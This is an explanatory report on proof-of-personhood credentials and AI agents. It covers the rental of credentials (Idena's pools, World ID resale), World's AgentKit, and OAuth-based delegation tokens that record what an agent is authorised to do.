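Suppose a stranger pays Marta $20 to let his agent use her credential for a month. When the agent joins the discussion forum, her phone sends the same pseudonym and the same kind of proof that it would send for her own agent. The proof is accurate, because an issuer did enrol her and she did agree to let the agent use her credential, but it doesn't show whose instructions the agent follows or who profits. The forum therefore can't refuse the stranger's agent without refusing hers. Theft is easier to deal with because the victim complains, whereas Marta and the stranger are both content with the deal and have a reason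 to keep quiet.

Porcelli's design gives each person a monthly quota of anonymous tokens. Porcelli lists people who sell their tokens among the seven adversaries the design has to face, and concedes that the design can't tell a rented token from a delegated one. The limit on visitors per person still holds. With a quota of one, an owner who sells her token gives up her only visit, so she and the buyer can't both appear at the same site that month.

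With a larger quota, the tokens are worth more to a buyer than to their owner. The owner's browser never reuses a token, because sites could then link her visits. But a buyer who doesn't mind being linked can use each token once at every site. If Marta sells 300 tokens, she gives up 300 visits, and the buyer gets 300 visits at every site that accepts tokens from her issuer.

### Idena's hidden pools

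The best evidence on renting comes from Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019 that set out to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, participants worldwide had the same two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, so that nobody could take the test for many accounts at once. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examined Idena's records up to May 2022 and found that bots did not get in, although a quick solver could manage two accounts and very occasionally three.

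Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up 20% of each account's earnings as a stake, and withdrawing the stake destroyed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the secret key could take the buyer's money and then the stake. The buyer would also have had to pass the puzzles every few weeks.

Operators instead recruited people, controlled their keys and paid them in local currency to turn up for each test. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people. The reward for one session ranged from $1.60 to $98, with a median of $14, for what Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate was about 15 minutes of work. At the median wages they use, 15 minutes of work cost about $0.55 in Russia and $0.18 in Indonesia. Nobody outside the pools knows what the operators paid. Idena put warnings on the test screen, but the pools kept growing.

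In March 2021 Idena tried to make pools visible by letting an operator run one server for many accounts without holding their keys, on condition that the whole pool had a single vote. This did make them visible, but it also made them cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27% of the network, while accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%.

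Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that one party controlled all the keys, such as accounts that acted at the same time or one right after another, and rewards that went to the operator and never came back. All 31 showed such signs. Transfers between pools suggested that some had the same owner, which left 23 separate entities. By May 2022 these 23, less than 0.6% of the network's independent participants, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

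The evidence that operators held the keys is strong, but it is less certain that the people behind the accounts were "puppets" who didn't understand what they had given up. The paper concedes that the same transactions would appear if members had knowingly asked an operator to handle everything, so the public ledger didn't distinguish exploitation from delegation. The evidence for exploitation is circumstantial: two of the largest operators said they paid people to take the tests, nobody advertised a key-keeping service or complained about one, and an Egyptian operator's video showed children taking part. Two of the paper's three authors hold Idena tokens, and one of them founded the project, but their findings are unflattering to it. The 40% figure is probably too low, because the study didn't examine 84 pools of intermediate size.

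The voting rule worked better than the tests. In May 2022, accounts outside pools made up 27% of the total but had about 89% of the votes, while the large pools had about 2.4%. But Idena could count a pool as one voter only because operators declared their pools to save money. A service that receives unlinkable pseudonyms cannot tell that 500 of them belong to one operator.

### What a credential sells for

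World, the iris-scanning issuer, has had trouble with resale since its early days. In 2023 Gizmodo repeated a report by the Chinese outlet BlockBeats that people in China were buying iris data from Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. The company, then called Worldcoin, replied that the black market was in verified World IDs rather than iris scans. It had detected several hundred cases when about 1.7 million people had signed up, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*. A traded World ID is the more serious problem for a service meant to count people, because the buyer can use it right away.

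In August 2024, Singapore police arrested five people over the trade in Worldcoin accounts and seized more than 200 phones, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested* (2024). Three of the men had allegedly recruited people to sign up and then taken over their accounts for cash. By September the police were investigating seven people, according to The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024). EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that the blockchain investigator ZachXBT more recently alleged that a black market in verified accounts had undermined the project's purpose. None of these reports establishes how many accounts have changed hands. The cases the company detected involved a tiny share of its users, but quiet sales are hard to detect.

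More recent prices come from RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 paid tasks listed there on one day that month for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Software had posted about a third of them. Eight tasks were requests for accounts at other companies, usually in bulk, at a median of $13 per worker. Four were requests for someone to stand in for another person at work, at about $60 an hour. The $25 that Porcelli quotes from this study is the median for all the tasks on the site, most of which did not involve fraud.

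People were interested, and one of the account tasks drew 87 applications. But the people or programs that posted the 303 tasks had filled almost none of the 12,049 places on offer, and 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no places filled. One of the researchers applied for a small, harmless task, did it and was never paid. The study is good evidence of what buyers offered and that people applied, but it provides little evidence of completed sales.

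A buyer may not need to rent a credential at all if an issuer is careless. DiResta recounts that the founder of Humanity Protocol, another issuer, admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that the company had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs" as human. A service that accepted those IDs would have been easier to fool than one that accepted only World's, even with World's resale problem.

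### When renting pays

*P* is what a buyer pays for a month's use of a credential. *q* is the chance that the owner suffers a sanction as a result, *S* is what the sanction would cost her, and *U* is the value of the use she gives up in the meantime. Renting pays for her if

*P* > *q* × *S* + *U*

The buyer will pay at most what he can earn with one more identity, so there is no deal if that is less than the right-hand side. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests measuring such schemes by what an attacker must pay for a second, third or *n*th identity. Ideally, the first would be free and no one could buy another at any price. In practice, each extra identity costs at most the rental price.

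As an invented example, suppose an operator earns $5 for each fake review on a site that limits each account to six reviews a month, so an account is worth $30 a month to him. Suppose also that the owner of a credential values access to the site at $10 a month, and that moderators catch one in ten rented accounts each month.

| Site's rules | Buyer pays at most | Owner who uses the site wants at least | Owner who doesn't use it wants at least |
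|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accounts per person, one-month ban | $3,000 | $1 | Almost nothing |
| One account per person, one-month ban | $30 | $11 | Almost nothing |
| One account per person, permanent ban | $30 | $130 | Almost nothing |

In the first row, the owner can keep an account for herself, so her expected loss is only a tenth of $10, or $1. A limit of one account cuts the buyer's offer by 99%. It also means she loses the month's use, worth $10, because the buyer occupies her only account. If a permanent ban would cost her, say, ten years of use worth $1,200, her expected loss from the ban is a tenth of that, or $120. Adding the lost month brings the total to $130, so she would turn down his $30.

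The last column shows the weakness of bans. Each ban applies only to the owner's pseudonym on one service, so it doesn't hurt someone who has no interest in that service, and her good standing elsewhere is unaffected. Buyers can look for such people. A banned owner can also claim that somebody stole her credential, and the service can't prove otherwise.

Criminal law could add to the owner's expected loss, but the police have to find the owner first. In 2024 Singapore's police warned people against selling their World accounts and said that owners would be liable if others misused them. The Singapore Police Force's *38 persons arrested and nine persons investigated for suspected money mule activities* (2025) describes people who answered adverts on the messaging app Telegram to sell or rent out their accounts with YouTrip, a payment service. One of the suspected offences carries up to three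 years in prison. A payment company can generally tell the police who owns an account, whereas a forum has only a pseudonym, so *q* is likely to be much smaller for a rented personhood credential. Even with named accounts, the police disrupted 335 Telegram usernames advertising this trade in about two months.

### Deterrents and what they cost an honest user

Expiry and re-authentication are the simplest deterrents, because they force a buyer to stay in touch with the owner and keep paying her. In Idena this helped stop account sales, but operators then paid people to attend the re-authentication sessions. Renewal raises the price of renting a credential by the value of the owner's time, which isn't much where people earn less than a dollar an hour. World is also adding checks that a live person is present, and in October it launched tools for banks that combine these checks with verification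 of AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

If Marta uses the credential only through her own agent, a one-minute check each month takes her 12 minutes a year. Idena's tests, at 15 minutes every two weeks, would take her six and a half hours a year. The network set the time of each test, and people who missed several in a row lost their accounts. A check at every use would deter renting better, but then her agent couldn't buy a ticket while she was in a meeting.

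Porcelli mentions two cryptographic deterrents that so far exist only on paper. In the first, a token reveals its owner if anyone uses it more than a set number of times in one context, such as one site in one month. A common way to build this relies on the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose Marta's identity is the number 7 and her phone picks the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* for this site and month. Each use gives the site one point on the line, at a value of *x* the site chooses. The first use gives (2, 13), which reveals nothing about her because infinitely many lines pass through that point. A second use gives (5, 22). The site can then work out that the slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3 and that the line starts at 13 − 2 × 3 = 7, Marta's identity. Real schemes use enormous numbers, and those that allow more than one use replace the line with a curve.

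The scheme doesn't require issuers to count anything, and an owner who rents to two buyers at once risks exposure if both use the same site. But if a buyer with 3,000 credentials uses each one only once, the scheme never reveals any of the owners. It enforces the per-person limit but doesn't make credentials harder to transfer.

Revealing the identity of anyone who visits a site twice could be harsh on honest people who delegate. If two of Marta's agents visit the same site without coordinating, or one crashes and tries again, the site can identify her. An ordinary limit would only block the second visit. To avoid being identified, Marta would need her phone to keep a count that all her agents share, and she would have to trust that the count was always right.

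The second deterrent is that a buyer can steal the secret behind a seller's token if she helps him use it. This worries her more if the secret also gives access to something valuable, such as money or official records. Otherwise, an owner who never uses her credential has little to lose.

This deterrent is the worst of the three for Marta. Helping her agent use a token would presumably expose her secret to the agent and to the company that runs it, so she would have to trust the company not to rob her, just as she would have to trust a buyer. A criminal who hijacked the agent might get the secret too. She could avoid this by using the token on her own phone and giving the agent only the logged-in session, but a dishonest owner could sell a session the same way.

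Porcelli notes that neither scheme is a standard and that wallets would need a new component to support them. Even if the schemes were standardized and wallets supported them, neither could distinguish a stranger's agent from Marta's. Both make it riskier to let anyone else use a credential, including an agent she is entitled to use.

### Is a small rental market tolerable?

Porcelli's answer is more or less yes, because the quota caps what each owner can sell. Someone who wants 3,000 identities has to pay 3,000 people, any of whom might reveal the arrangement. Ohlhaver and colleagues, whose study is the strongest evidence that renting happens, warn against trying to eliminate pools. They argue that telling bad arrangements from good ones would require either total surveillance or control over what people say to each other.

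This argument is convincing for things that people can buy anyway. If a ticket tout rents 100 credentials and uses them to buy 400 tickets, fans lose those tickets and 100 people make a little money, but organisers already deal with worse touting than that.

It is much less convincing when a service counts opinions. In the first railway consultation described earlier, 4,000 residents opposed the closure and 1,000 supported it. A property developer who wanted the land could reverse the majority with 3,001 rented credentials and an agent to write the comments. At RentAHuman's median of $13 for an account, the credentials would cost about $39,000. Buying the result of the second consultation would have cost more, because agents had made commenting easier and brought in 200,000 comments. The losing side would have needed about 36,000 more, at a cost of roughly $470,000.

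In this example, one comment in 5,000 hardly ever changes the outcome, so a resident who sells hers for $13 gives up almost nothing and is better off. The harm falls on everyone else who uses the railway, and the formula for the owner's decision leaves it out.

The money also matters most to the poorest people. At the Indonesian wage in the Idena study, $13 is about 18 hours' pay. In a poll open to people in many countries, or in one very unequal country, buyers would get most of their votes from the poorest participants, whose own views would then not be counted. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that paying people for access to their accounts becomes much like buying votes and gives richer people more influence.

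Secret ballots protect elections against vote buying because a buyer can't check how the seller voted. Cryptographers have built online voting schemes with the same property, in which voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. A rented credential gets around both protections by letting the buyer's own agent cast the vote, so the buyer doesn't need proof.

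## How can a verified person pass proof of personhood to an agent?

For delegation to work, the agent needs its own proof that it acts for a verified person. The 2024 paper on personhood credentials proposed such a proof, and World, which issues credentials based on iris scans, released a working version in 2026.

### Verified delegation

Adler and colleagues list three kinds of deception that personhood credentials could reduce: invented people, swarms of bots, and "misleading agents", which misrepresent whose goals they serve. They propose verified delegation to counter misleading agents. The haggling assistants and auction bidders described earlier rely on this kind of delegation. The agent's proof is based on its principal's credential, so the service can tell which agents share a principal.

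Proof of personhood shows that a real person is behind an agent, but not whose goals the agent serves. Suppose an agent joins a forum discussion about the railway line and claims to speak for a commuter, but a property developer's employee runs it. The employee is a real person with a valid credential, so the agent passes even though its claim is false.

### How World's AgentKit works

To get a World ID, Marta visits an Orb, a camera about the size of a football that scans her irises. Her phone keeps a private key, and World adds her enrolment to a shared list. When a website requests proof, the phone gives a zero-knowledge proof that its key belongs to someone on the list. According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, nobody who checks the proof can learn which entry is hers, as long as the key doesn't leak. Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals* describes an identifier that the phone derives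 from the app requesting proof and the action she is taking, much like Marta's pseudonym at the forum.

On March 17, 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, a set of software tools that extends x402. Programs use x402, a protocol from Coinbase and Cloudflare, to pay for web pages and data.

In DL Research's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, Dominik Clemente, who works on the project, says payment alone is not enough because agents that can pay can also buy up every ticket to a concert. He mentions Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, where some people posed as bots and others ran large networks of them.

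Marta sets up an agent in three steps, which AgentLair (2026) describes:

1. The agent gets a wallet, which is a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs with the private key, and anyone can see the address that goes with the public one.
2. Marta runs a command on her computer that includes this address and displays a QR code. She scans the code with World's app and approves the delegation.
3. AgentBook, a program on a public blockchain, records the agent's address together with an anonymous identifier for Marta.

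Marta does this once per wallet. This is safer than letting the agent impersonate her, because the agent never receives the key to her World ID. Someone who breaks into the agent can pose as her agent, but not as Marta on a site that asks for an ordinary World ID proof.

### Two agents and one allowance

Exa sells web search to AI agents and lets people try it free through AgentKit. Suppose Marta has registered two agents, one planning a holiday and the other looking for a bicycle. The holiday agent sends Exa a search without an account or a payment. Exa replies with the 402 code, a price and a challenge. The challenge is a short text containing Exa's web address, the time and a random string. The agent signs the text with its wallet key and repeats the request. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook, finds Marta's identifier and adds one to the count it keeps for her.

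According to Exa's *World AgentKit*, each person gets 100 free searches and 100 free requests for page contents a month. If the holiday agent makes 70 searches and the bicycle agent makes 30, the next search from either one costs money. Exa doesn't report how many free requests remain, so the bicycle agent may run out of searches without knowing that the holiday agent used some of them.

Exa's limit covers only free requests, so an agent that wants 5,000 searches can pay for them. This also keeps the rental value of a credential low here, because renting one saves only the price of 100 searches and 100 page requests a month.

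Services can also use the proof to offer unlimited free access or discounts, according to Worldcoin's *Using AgentKit as an Agent*, a set of instructions for agents. Browserbase, which runs web browsers in the cloud for agents, gives agents that pay and have a valid proof a "Verified" browser, which bot-blocking companies recognise. Agents that only pay get a standard browser. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* mentions no limit per person. If there is none, one verified person could unlock these browsers for thousands of agents, so the requirement would exclude only operators who can't find one verified person willing to help.

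### The same identifier at every service

Exa can count Marta's two agents together because AgentBook links both wallets to one identifier. Every other service almost certainly gets the same identifier, because Marta registers each wallet once, before the agent contacts any service, and every service looks up that public record. In the earlier notation, her phone computes *F*(*s*, *d*) with AgentBook as *d*.

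Exa and Browserbase could therefore compare their records and find that the same person uses both. Using a separate wallet for each service wouldn't help her, since they would all carry her identifier. The blockchain is also public, so anyone could list all the wallets she has registered and look up each one's payments. If she gives one shop her name and a delivery address, that shop can link them to all of those wallets and payments.

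Clemente calls AgentKit "fully privacy-preserving and anonymous". It is anonymous in that AgentBook contains no names, but it doesn't provide the unlinkable pseudonymity that Adler and colleagues require, even though ordinary World ID proofs are meant to. Some descriptions of AgentKit obscure this difference. Niels (2026) writes in *World AgentKit Explained* that the agent presents a zero-knowledge proof to each website, but in Exa's account the agent sends an ordinary signature from a wallet that anyone can recognise.

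World has since changed the underlying system. World ID 4.0, announced on April 17, makes a separate proof for each service, with nullifiers that work only once, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Clemente had said in March that the full version of AgentKit would depend on 4.0 and benefit from its better privacy. But the change doesn't automatically fix AgentBook. Exa needs to recognise Marta on her hundredth search, which it can't do with a nullifier that changes every time, and the identifiers already on the blockchain will stay there.

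AgentBook would need an identifier that stays the same within one service and differs between services. *zkagent*, a plan for software that nobody has built yet, describes one. Marta's phone would combine a secret from her passport's chip with the website's name to make a tag, which all her agents would use on that site.

Separate tags for each site are less convenient than AgentBook, where Marta has to act only once, because an agent needs her phone whenever it reaches a new site. If an agent compares forty shops overnight, either the phone has to respond without her or the agent has to hold the secret, and then a thief who breaks into the agent gets the secret too.

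### What the agent may do, and for how long

Tiago Sada, product chief at World's developer, Tools for Humanity, has compared AgentKit to giving an agent "power of attorney", according to Niels. The comparison overstates what AgentKit does, because an AgentBook entry connects a wallet to a person but doesn't record what the agent may do. If Marta's agent overspends on a bicycle, the marketplace can see that she once registered the agent, but not that she set a spending limit.

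The signed challenge names one website and one resource, and by default it expires after five minutes. An eavesdropper who copies the signature therefore can't use it elsewhere or later. These limits don't restrict the agent, which can sign a new challenge at any time.

Worldcoin's instructions include a command for registering a wallet but none for removing one, and they give no expiry date for registrations. A public register should make revocation easier than it is with a paper power of attorney, since every service consults the register anyway, but only if Marta can delete her entry and services check the register each time.

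A thief who copies the agent's private key can spend whatever money is in the wallet, use up Marta's allowances and get her identifier banned. She can empty the wallet and set up a new one, but the thief's requests still count as hers as long as the old entry remains. A service that bans the identifier also shuts out her other agents, and because the identifier is the same everywhere, services that share a list of banned users could all shut them out.

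World ID 4.0 lets people replace and revoke their own keys (not their agent's) and name a "recovery agent" in case they lose one, Coinlive reports. *Self Agent ID*, a rival register that checks passports instead of irises, includes a "guardian" who can help after someone compromises an agent.

A registration with no end date is also easier to rent out. Idena's operators had to pay people to turn up every few weeks, but a stranger renting Marta's registration would need her to scan only one QR code.

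### What World has offered since

In June, World opened AgentKit to people who use general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The user connects her World ID through a web interface, creates an access key and links it to the agent. As a demonstration, World offered 500 "Human in the Loop" hats, one per verified person. Agents searched for the shop with Exa, navigated it, applied a discount and placed the order. People in the US, Germany, Japan and the UK claimed all 500, according to Unchained, and no one got a second hat by running more agents.

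The demonstration is good evidence that the whole process works, from registration to purchase, but weaker evidence that the limit would hold if people tried hard to get around it. Resellers have much more to gain from concert tickets than from a promotional hat, and 500 buyers is a small number for an issuer that has verified about 18 million people.

On October 2, World published a post on how people might delegate proofs to agents. World argued that shops will want to limit purchases per person because the number of agents, unlike the number of people, can grow without limit. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), World cited Amazon's blocking of Muse, Meta's assistant, as an example of current problems.

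It's not clear that AgentKit would have helped Muse, since Amazon knew that real customers had sent it but wanted the right to refuse agents no matter who sent them.

World announced its banking package later that month. According to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026), it combines the World ID app, a check for Zoom calls and AgentKit, and covers banks' internal systems and their dealings with customers. The adopters named so far seem more interested in people than in agents. Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that Bain Capital and VanEck are adopting the technology and that financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. On Zoom, a verified participant appears with a small blue badge.

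World is winding down the cryptocurrency giveaways it used to attract users and relying more on income from paid verification for companies, apps and agents, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reported that World's foundation raised $52.5 million in July, partly for work on agents. People who enrolled for the cryptocurrency may have little other use for a World ID, which would make theirs the cheapest to rent.

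### Irises, regulators and coverage

Regulators in Kenya, Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea have suspended or investigated World over its collection of biometric data. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that World's 2023 data collection in the country had been illegal, and Spain ordered the company to delete the iris data it had gathered there, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Critics quoted in the article argue that a worldwide identity system based on irises carries risks that cryptography can't remove.

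World replies that it doesn't keep the raw images after verification and that its proofs reveal nothing about the person. Sada told Fortune that everything is "open source and auditable". This reasonably answers the worry that World is building a collection of eye images, but it is a weaker answer to the Kenyan ruling, which concerned how the company collected the data. Anyone can inspect the software, but that doesn't let them inspect a particular Orb. WorldDAO's text describes the Orb as the one component that users have to trust.

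AI CERTs raises a different objection: World controls AgentBook, so a failure or policy change at World could disrupt every service that relies on AgentBook. Clemente answers that the system has to stay open and decentralised, and that version 4.0 lets other companies build the apps that hold people's keys. That would reduce dependence on World's app, but services would still depend on the register.

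Coverage is a more immediate problem. World ID enrolment grew from 12 million to more than 18 million people in a year, according to UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?*, but Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* reports that only about 1.1 million of the sign-ups were in North America. An American shop that admitted only agents backed by a World ID would turn away nearly everyone's agent. Exa and Browserbase avoid this by treating the proof as a bonus and serving any agent that pays.

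World is trying to widen access. Its app also accepts government documents as proof of details such as age, and offers a quick phone check that someone is present. Clemente expects future versions of AgentKit to accept passports. This would bring in many more people but make the count of unique people less reliable. Unless World can match a passport to an iris, someone could register once with each, count as two people, and get 200 free searches from Exa.

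### Asking for any credential

The x401 protocol from the identity company Proof lets a website ask an agent for any credential the site chooses, such as a personhood credential, a proof of age or a document that names the company the agent buys for.

Proof's partnerships suggest that it has business customers in mind. In July it launched credentials that tie a verified person to a company and can extend that person's authority to an AI agent (Jadhav, 2026, *Proof, Enigma link KYB to authorized people, AI agents with biometrics*). In September it was testing a way for agents to present reusable identity credentials when they propose transactions in a digital wallet (Jadhav, 2026, *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet*). In October it announced a demonstration with Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, of identity and payment protocols working together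 (PYMNTS, 2026, *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions*). These are launches, tests and demonstrations, so they provide less evidence of use than even the 500 hats.

x401 lets a site choose what information to ask for. This suits a supplier that receives an order for 40,000 screws and wants to know which company will pay. An anonymous proof of personhood would be of little use to it. On a discussion forum, the same flexibility could bring back the privacy problem of asking for a selfie with a passport, because the forum could ask for users' names.

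Whether a per-person limit holds depends on the credential. If a site accepts proof that the agent's user has a bank account, someone with accounts at four banks may be able to appear as four customers.

### An agent without a key

human.tech, which makes digital wallets and identity tools, concentrates on the danger that AgentKit leaves open, a stolen or misused key. In its system the agent never holds one. When the agent wants to make a payment, secure hardware on the company's servers checks the request against limits that the owner has set, and produces the signature only if the payment is within them. For anything more consequential the owner has to approve, for example with a fingerprint or face scan. A separate tool does the same for passwords. The agent asks to use a service by name, and the tool supplies the password without showing it to the agent.

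The system therefore enforces the scope of the delegation. human.tech's *For AI Agents* says that an agent hijacked by instructions on a web page "has nothing to leak". That is probably right about keys and passwords, but a hijacked agent could still spend up to the limit on the wrong thing, or send embarrassing messages through an account it is allowed to use. Marta also has to trust the company's hardware, or choose an option that splits the signing between that hardware and an outside network.

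A separate part of the system, Human Passport, handles proof of personhood by letting a service confirm that an agent acts for a real, unique person. It grew out of Gitcoin Passport, which gave people points for different kinds of evidence, such as established online accounts and identity checks, and let each service decide how many points were enough. People can qualify without an iris scan or a government passport. But points are a weaker guarantee of uniqueness, because a person with enough spare accounts may be able to qualify twice.

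| System | Root of trust | What the service learns | Does a per-person limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentKit | Iris scan | An enrolled person registered this wallet, and an identifier that other services see too | Yes, among people with a World ID |
| x401 | Any issuer the site accepts | Whatever the site asks for, possibly a name | Only if the credential is limited to one per person |
| Human Passport | Several kinds of evidence | The agent acts for a person who seems to be unique | Roughly |
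| Self Agent ID | Passport chip | Someone with a passport registered the agent, with optional checks of age and sanctions lists | One per passport |

After irises, passports seem to be the most reliable basis for counting people. According to the plan for zkagent, a banned user can't return to a service because "there is no second passport to re-register with". But many people have two nationalities, and every passport eventually expires. If the secret comes from the chip, a new passport could give its holder a new tag.

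## How do agent-authentication standards record who authorised what?

World's AgentKit links an agent's wallet to a person, but its register cannot record a spending limit, a destination or an end date. Before AI agents existed, engineers wrote limits like these into digital tokens so that ordinary apps could act for their users. Most proposals for agents extend the two standards that came from that work, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect.

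### Access without the password

Hardt (2012) points out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that an app that logs in as its user, as the budgeting apps did with banks, also has to store the user's password, usually in readable form. A thief who breaks into any one of these apps can then get into the user's account.

Under OAuth 2.0, the app gets an access token instead of the user's password, like the tokens that banks now give budgeting apps. Each token has a specific scope and lifetime. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs pictures from a photo-sharing site. If Marta wants prints, she logs in to the photo site's authorisation server and approves access. The server then sends her browser back to the printing service with a one-off code. The printing service sends the code directly to the server, proves its identity, and receives the access token.

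Issuing a code first keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might copy it. Many apps also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires, even if Marta is away. South and colleagues point out that continued access in the user's absence was a key requirement for OAuth, and an agent that works overnight needs it too.

An access token lets the printing service open Marta's photo album but doesn't identify her. OpenID Connect extends OAuth to do this (Sakimura, 2023, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*). The server that logs her in, her "OpenID provider", also issues an ID token, a signed statement that includes an identifier for her. "Sign in with Google" buttons work this way.

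An OpenID Connect provider can give each app a different identifier for the same user. Apereo's *Pairwise Identifiers*, the documentation for an open-source login system, describes identifiers that only the login system can trace back to the user. They closely resemble per-service pseudonyms, but the provider can link them all to one another, and OpenID Connect doesn't stop one person from having several accounts with a provider.

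### Three tokens for an agent

In January 2025 South and colleagues proposed using this machinery for AI agents. Marta logs in to her OpenID provider and registers her agent there, or the company that supplies the agent does so in the background. When the agent contacts a service, it can present three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the same one that an ordinary login produces.
- The agent-ID token identifies this particular agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
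- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. Marta signs it herself. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including their hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. It can also contain the scope, an expiry time and an address where the service can check whether she has revoked it.

South and colleagues use an invented medical example to show why a service might need information about an agent's limitations. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it everything a doctor would see, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the portal had a record that the agent couldn't process video, it could have requested that a person review the recording.

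The proposal reduces privacy because the provider takes part in every login and can follow the agent from site to site. South and colleagues suggest that users could instead hold "verifiable credentials", signed statements they can present without going through a provider. These reveal less, but developers have fewer tested tools for them, so South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to work best in practice.

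### From a sentence to a scope

People would rather tell an agent what to do in ordinary language, but a server can't reliably enforce an instruction like "don't touch anything sensitive". South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to be the only control, because the model may misread them or follow text an attacker has planted. Formal policy languages are precise, but few users would write in one.

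Under their solution, an AI model drafts the rules, the user approves them and conventional software enforces them. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write in the folders about "projectAlpha", except the financial ones. A language model turns this into a list of permitted folders and explicitly excludes one called "financials2023". The user corrects the list if necessary and approves it. From then on the file system refuses access to anything outside the list, even if someone has hijacked the agent.

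The rules mostly concern resources, such as folders, accounts or sums of money. South and colleagues prefer these to rules about tasks, such as "drafting a financial report", because a server can recognise a folder more easily than a task.

They concede that users will miss some translation errors, especially in long policies, and that attackers may try to trick the model that drafts the rules. Rules also go out of date. A policy that excludes "financials2023" by name may not cover a folder a colleague creates the following year.

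### A flight under €400

Suppose Marta tells her agent, "Book me a flight to Lisbon for under €400 by Friday." A model drafts the scope, and she approves it on her phone. The agent then needs a token it can show to the airline.

A 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describes how to get one. The agent hands in a token for Marta and a token for itself, and the authorisation server returns a single token that names them both. For simplicity, suppose that her provider runs this server and that the airline trusts it. The token might contain the following:

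| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | Marta's provider | Shows who signed the token |
| sub (subject) | marta-7f3 | Identifies the user |
| act (actor) | travel-agent-22 | Identifies the agent |
| aud (audience) | The airline | Stops other companies from accepting it |
| authorization_details | Buy one ticket to Lisbon for at most €400 in total | Sets the scope |
| exp (expiry) | Friday, 23:59 | Ends the authority |

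The airline's server checks the provider's signature and confirms that the token is meant for this airline and hasn't expired. It should also check that the software presenting the token is the agent named in it, for instance by asking the software to sign something with its own key. Then the server compares the booking with the scope. On Thursday the agent finds a fare of €372 and adds a suitcase for €35. The total of €407 exceeds the limit in the scope, so the server refuses. The agent removes the suitcase and the sale goes through. The airline's records show that Marta was the customer and that an agent made the purchase.

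If the agent had handed in only Marta's token, the new token would have had a subject but no actor. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and it can happen even when the token has a narrow scope and expires in a minute. A spending limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the airline knows it is dealing with software. The authorisation server decides whether to name the agent, even when the agent has handed in its own token as well as Marta's.

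A limit can also fail when several requests arrive at once. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe two payments that each read the same unspent balance and are both approved. They work for ChainIT, which sells a system that reserves the money before approving a payment, but the problem is real. The airline could avoid it by marking Marta's one ticket as taken before it starts the sale. If the agent had a second token for another airline, neither airline would see the other's sale, so the provider would have to issue one token at a time to prevent a double purchase.

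### When the agent passes the job on

Suppose Marta's agent finds the flight and asks a specialised booking agent, run by another company, to buy it. The booking agent exchanges the token for a new one. The subject is still Marta, but the actor field now identifies the booking agent and contains a second actor field identifying Marta's agent, so the airline can read the whole chain.

Under the token exchange standard, a service may base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as "informational only". If the airline had blocked Marta's agent for making fraudulent bookings, it would still have to accept this booking as long as the booking agent was in good standing.

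The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The provider could restrict the booking agent to this flight, at €372, for the next ten minutes, or let it spend up to the full €400 until Friday. An exchange doesn't normally link the two tokens either, so if Marta withdraws her agent's authority, the booking agent's token may keep working until it expires.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, calls this kind of revocation largely unsolved. It recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a token, so that a late cancellation does less damage. It also describes tokens called macaroons and biscuits, whose holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. These suit agents that quickly hand work to one another, but they are even harder to cancel, because the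 issuer may not know who holds the restricted copies.

South and colleagues suggest checking whether the second agent has understood its task. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data, and the accounting agent first states how it understands the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions. The user or the first agent approves this interpretation, and the system logs it. If the first agent gives the approval, it will presumably approve its own mistakes too.

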